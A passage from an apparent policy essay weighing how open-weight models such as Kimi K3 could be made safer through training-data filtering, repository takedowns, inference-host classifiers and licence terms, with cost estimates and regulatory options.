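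The measured cost of filtering is small compared with that of training, and some tests are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated network attack costs about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Experts cost much more, and a university laboratory may not be able to afford them, though a company like Moonshot can. The rule should therefore exempt models that are clearly too weak to help with a serious attack, and public bodies should share their tests with small developers whose models the rule covers.

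Open models are valuable enough to justify this effort. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to the developer, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a ban on Chinese open models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American labs. It cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

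Filtering can preserve most of these benefits. After filtering, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The unfiltered version might have scored higher, so this result doesn't show how much filtering affected the model's coding ability, but the released model is plainly still useful to programmers.

National borders are a more serious problem for upstream duties than cost. A British law could bind companies that publish or host models in Britain, but an attacker there could download an unfiltered model from a site abroad. Banning British firms from using that model would hurt honest firms and barely hinder the attacker. Rules in the developer's own country have a better chance of working. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws,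 Baptista reports. It isn't clear that a general coding model would count. A strict rule in one country also achieves much less if developers elsewhere keep releasing comparable models unfiltered, since attackers can use those instead.

### Hosting companies

Two kinds of company host open models. Repositories such as Hugging Face store the files for others to download, while inference hosts run the model and sell access to it.

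Repositories can refuse to host copies modified for abuse. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, notes that enforcement depends on logins, so it works better against people who upload models than people who download them. Reviewing every model before publication would also be slow and might make the repository more like a publisher than a neutral platform. Taking down a dangerous copy makes it harder to find but doesn't affect copies people already have.

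Inference hosts can do more, especially with a model as large as K3. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fill twenty 80-gigabyte H100 chips and in practice require three machines with eight chips each. At the March 2026 contract price, that comes to

24 chips × $2.35 = $56.40 an hour, or about $494,000 a year

A well-funded criminal group could pay for a week or two, but most people will use a host, which can restore some of the control the developer gave up. Microsoft's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page says the company runs an earlier Kimi model's prompts and answers through harm classifiers by default. Databricks, a data-software company, offers K3 with guardrails and usage monitoring, and its terms for Kimi models let it suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation.

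Hosting can involve several firms. When a customer uses K3 through Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft handles identity and billing while Fireworks AI runs the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* page labels the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems. Microsoft is better placed to check who the customer is, and Fireworks to check what the customer asks the model. If a rule told only "the host" to look for misuse, each firm might expect the other to do it.

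Hosts could also help pay for removal. K3's licence requires any company selling access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed that. Moonshot could use these agreements to require safeguards and to charge hosts for safety work, though people running private copies would pay nothing. A 1% charge on $12.3 million of hosted sales would raise $123,000, which equals the earlier estimate of the cost of filtering ten trillion tokens.

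Regulators can often reach a host more easily than a foreign developer. The United States can inspect Microsoft or Databricks without Moonshot's cooperation, and it could require them to offer the most capable open models only if the developer has published adequate tests and a clear account of what it filtered. Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to do the filtering and testing, because it would otherwise lose some of its largest resellers.
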